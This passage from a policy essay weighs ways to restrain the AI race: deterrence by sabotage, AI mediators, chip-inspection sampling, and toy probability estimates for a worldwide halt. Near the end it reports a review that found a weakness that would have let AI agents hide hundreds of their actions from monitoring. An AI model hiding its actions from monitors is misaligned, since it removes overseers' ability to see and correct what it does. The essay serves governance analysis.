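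Amodei asks for much less than MIRI does. He wants development to continue at a controlled pace, beginning with democracies. His proposal would be easier to adopt, but once it included China it would need many of the same inspections, since he too worries about secret cheating. It also would not satisfy anyone who agrees with MIRI that a slower pace would give too little time to learn how to make a superintelligence safe.

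### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

States might restrain each other without a formal agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, they sabotage its project, with anything from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on a data centre. Each state knows this, so none tries. The paper claims that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

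Deterrence is attractive because it requires less agreement about AI. A state has reason to stop a rival's project whether it expects the rival to lose control of the resulting AI or to succeed and use it against them. Leaders who dismissed the idea of an AI takeover could therefore still deter each other. Hendrycks and colleagues think that voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the military competition, but that a credible threat might.

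Suppose a secret project is worth 10 to a government if it works and −5 if rivals sabotage it, compared with not trying. The government will not try if the chance of sabotage is above 10/15, or two-thirds. If rivals would discover 80 per cent of such projects and disable 80 per cent of those they found, the chance is 0.64, and the government will go ahead. If they would discover 90 per cent instead, the chance is 0.72, which is enough to deter it. Deterrence can therefore depend on small differences in how well states can detect each other's projects, and a project that needs 800 chips is much easier to hide than one that needs 29,000.

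A government may also make the opposite mistake and bomb a data centre that was training a translation system, wrongly believing that its rival was about to build a superintelligence. To make this less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, let others see into their data centres, and build them far from cities. These measures need some cooperation, so rivals relying on deterrence would still need to share information.

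Sabotage may also only postpone the problem. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A government would have to keep finding and disabling AI projects for as long as chips and methods remained available. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also propose measures against the spread of dangerous AI, such as records of where advanced chips are, chips that report their own location, and better protection against the theft of models.

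### How AI could help rivals reach and check an agreement

Supporters can reply that MIRI's treaty, like its call for a halt, needs leaders who believe in the danger. They can add that the coordination tools Forethought proposes could later help with negotiation and verification.

Suppose one government would accept a pause of 6 to 18 months and another wants at least 12. Any length from 12 to 18 months would suit both. But if the first admits that it could accept 18, the second will insist on 18, so each may exaggerate its demands until the talks fail. Forethought suggests that an AI mediator could consider both governments' limits in complete confidence and tell them only that a deal exists. It could also examine thousands of possible agreements and work out which coalitions of countries might support each, which no team of diplomats has time to do.

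Confidentiality would not make the parties honest with the mediator. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, for one buyer and one seller with private valuations, generally no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal if both may misstate their positions, both may walk away and nobody subsidises the exchange. This result also applies to an AI mediator. The AI might still find many agreements that human negotiators would miss, particularly when talks fail because there are too many parties and too little time.

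Verification may be the more valuable use. Forethought imagines AI arms inspectors that governments could trust not to leak sensitive information. If a country secretly used 1 per cent of its registered chips for a banned run, a random inspection of 300 registered chips would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one used in the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how an inspector could then learn what a chip had been used for. The chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training, and the inspector would repeat part of the declared training to see if it produced the same snapshot.

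These methods cannot find unregistered chips. To find them, inspectors would need sales records from chip factories, satellite images, electricity data and informers. AI could search these records for gaps, but the country under inspection could use AI to fill the gaps with plausible forgeries. Lie detection would help very little, because even if rivals knew that a leader's promise was sincere, they would not know what a later government would do.

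A review of one cooperative company suggests that checking will be difficult. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would get less access and much less cooperation.

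Forethought suggests that very robust AI systems might even enforce some treaty terms themselves. This could deter cheating, since no government could persuade the systems not to act. But it would be dangerous if the terms turned out to be wrong, and Forethought warns that humanity might lock in certain choices before it is wise enough to make them. Letting people amend the treaty would make mistakes easier to correct, but would also make the treaty easier to break.

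### Whether better beliefs are necessary or sufficient

For a worldwide halt to be agreed, at least the American and Chinese leaders would have to come to believe that the risk of losing control of AI outweighs what they could gain by winning, and each would have to believe that the other had reached the same view. A serious accident might persuade both governments without help from AI tools, as might ordinary scientific evidence from people they trust. Weaker kinds of restraint do not require a shared belief in the danger. Rivalry alone led to the American chip controls, and it could produce deterrence.

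Better beliefs are not enough. The employees who signed the July letter understood the danger and named the competitive pressure that kept their companies from slowing down, but they could not remove that pressure. A president who shared their view could remove much of it within the United States by law, but removing it in China would require inspections, limits on research and some way of dealing with countries that stayed out.

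A calculation with invented probabilities shows how these requirements combine. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the necessary leaders come to believe in the danger in time, a 30 per cent chance that they then agree on a halt, and a 50 per cent chance that the halt lasts until somebody makes AI safe. The chance of success is then 3 per cent (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5). If AI advisers doubled the first probability, the chance of success would rise to 6 per cent. If tools for negotiation and verification also raised the other two to 40 and 70 per cent, it would rise to about 11 per cent.

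On these figures, work on beliefs adds 3 percentage points alone but more than 5 if the other tools also exist, because leaders who believe in the danger can then act on it. A critic would point out that the plan still fails almost nine times in ten. A supporter would answer that MIRI's treaty depends on the same three steps.

The calculation also shows that the advice has to reach the president and the few people he listens to on AI, because they would have to decide whether to offer China a deal. Yudkowsky's imaginary bot would have spent its effort on Twitter users, a much larger audience, and most Americans already want AI to slow down.
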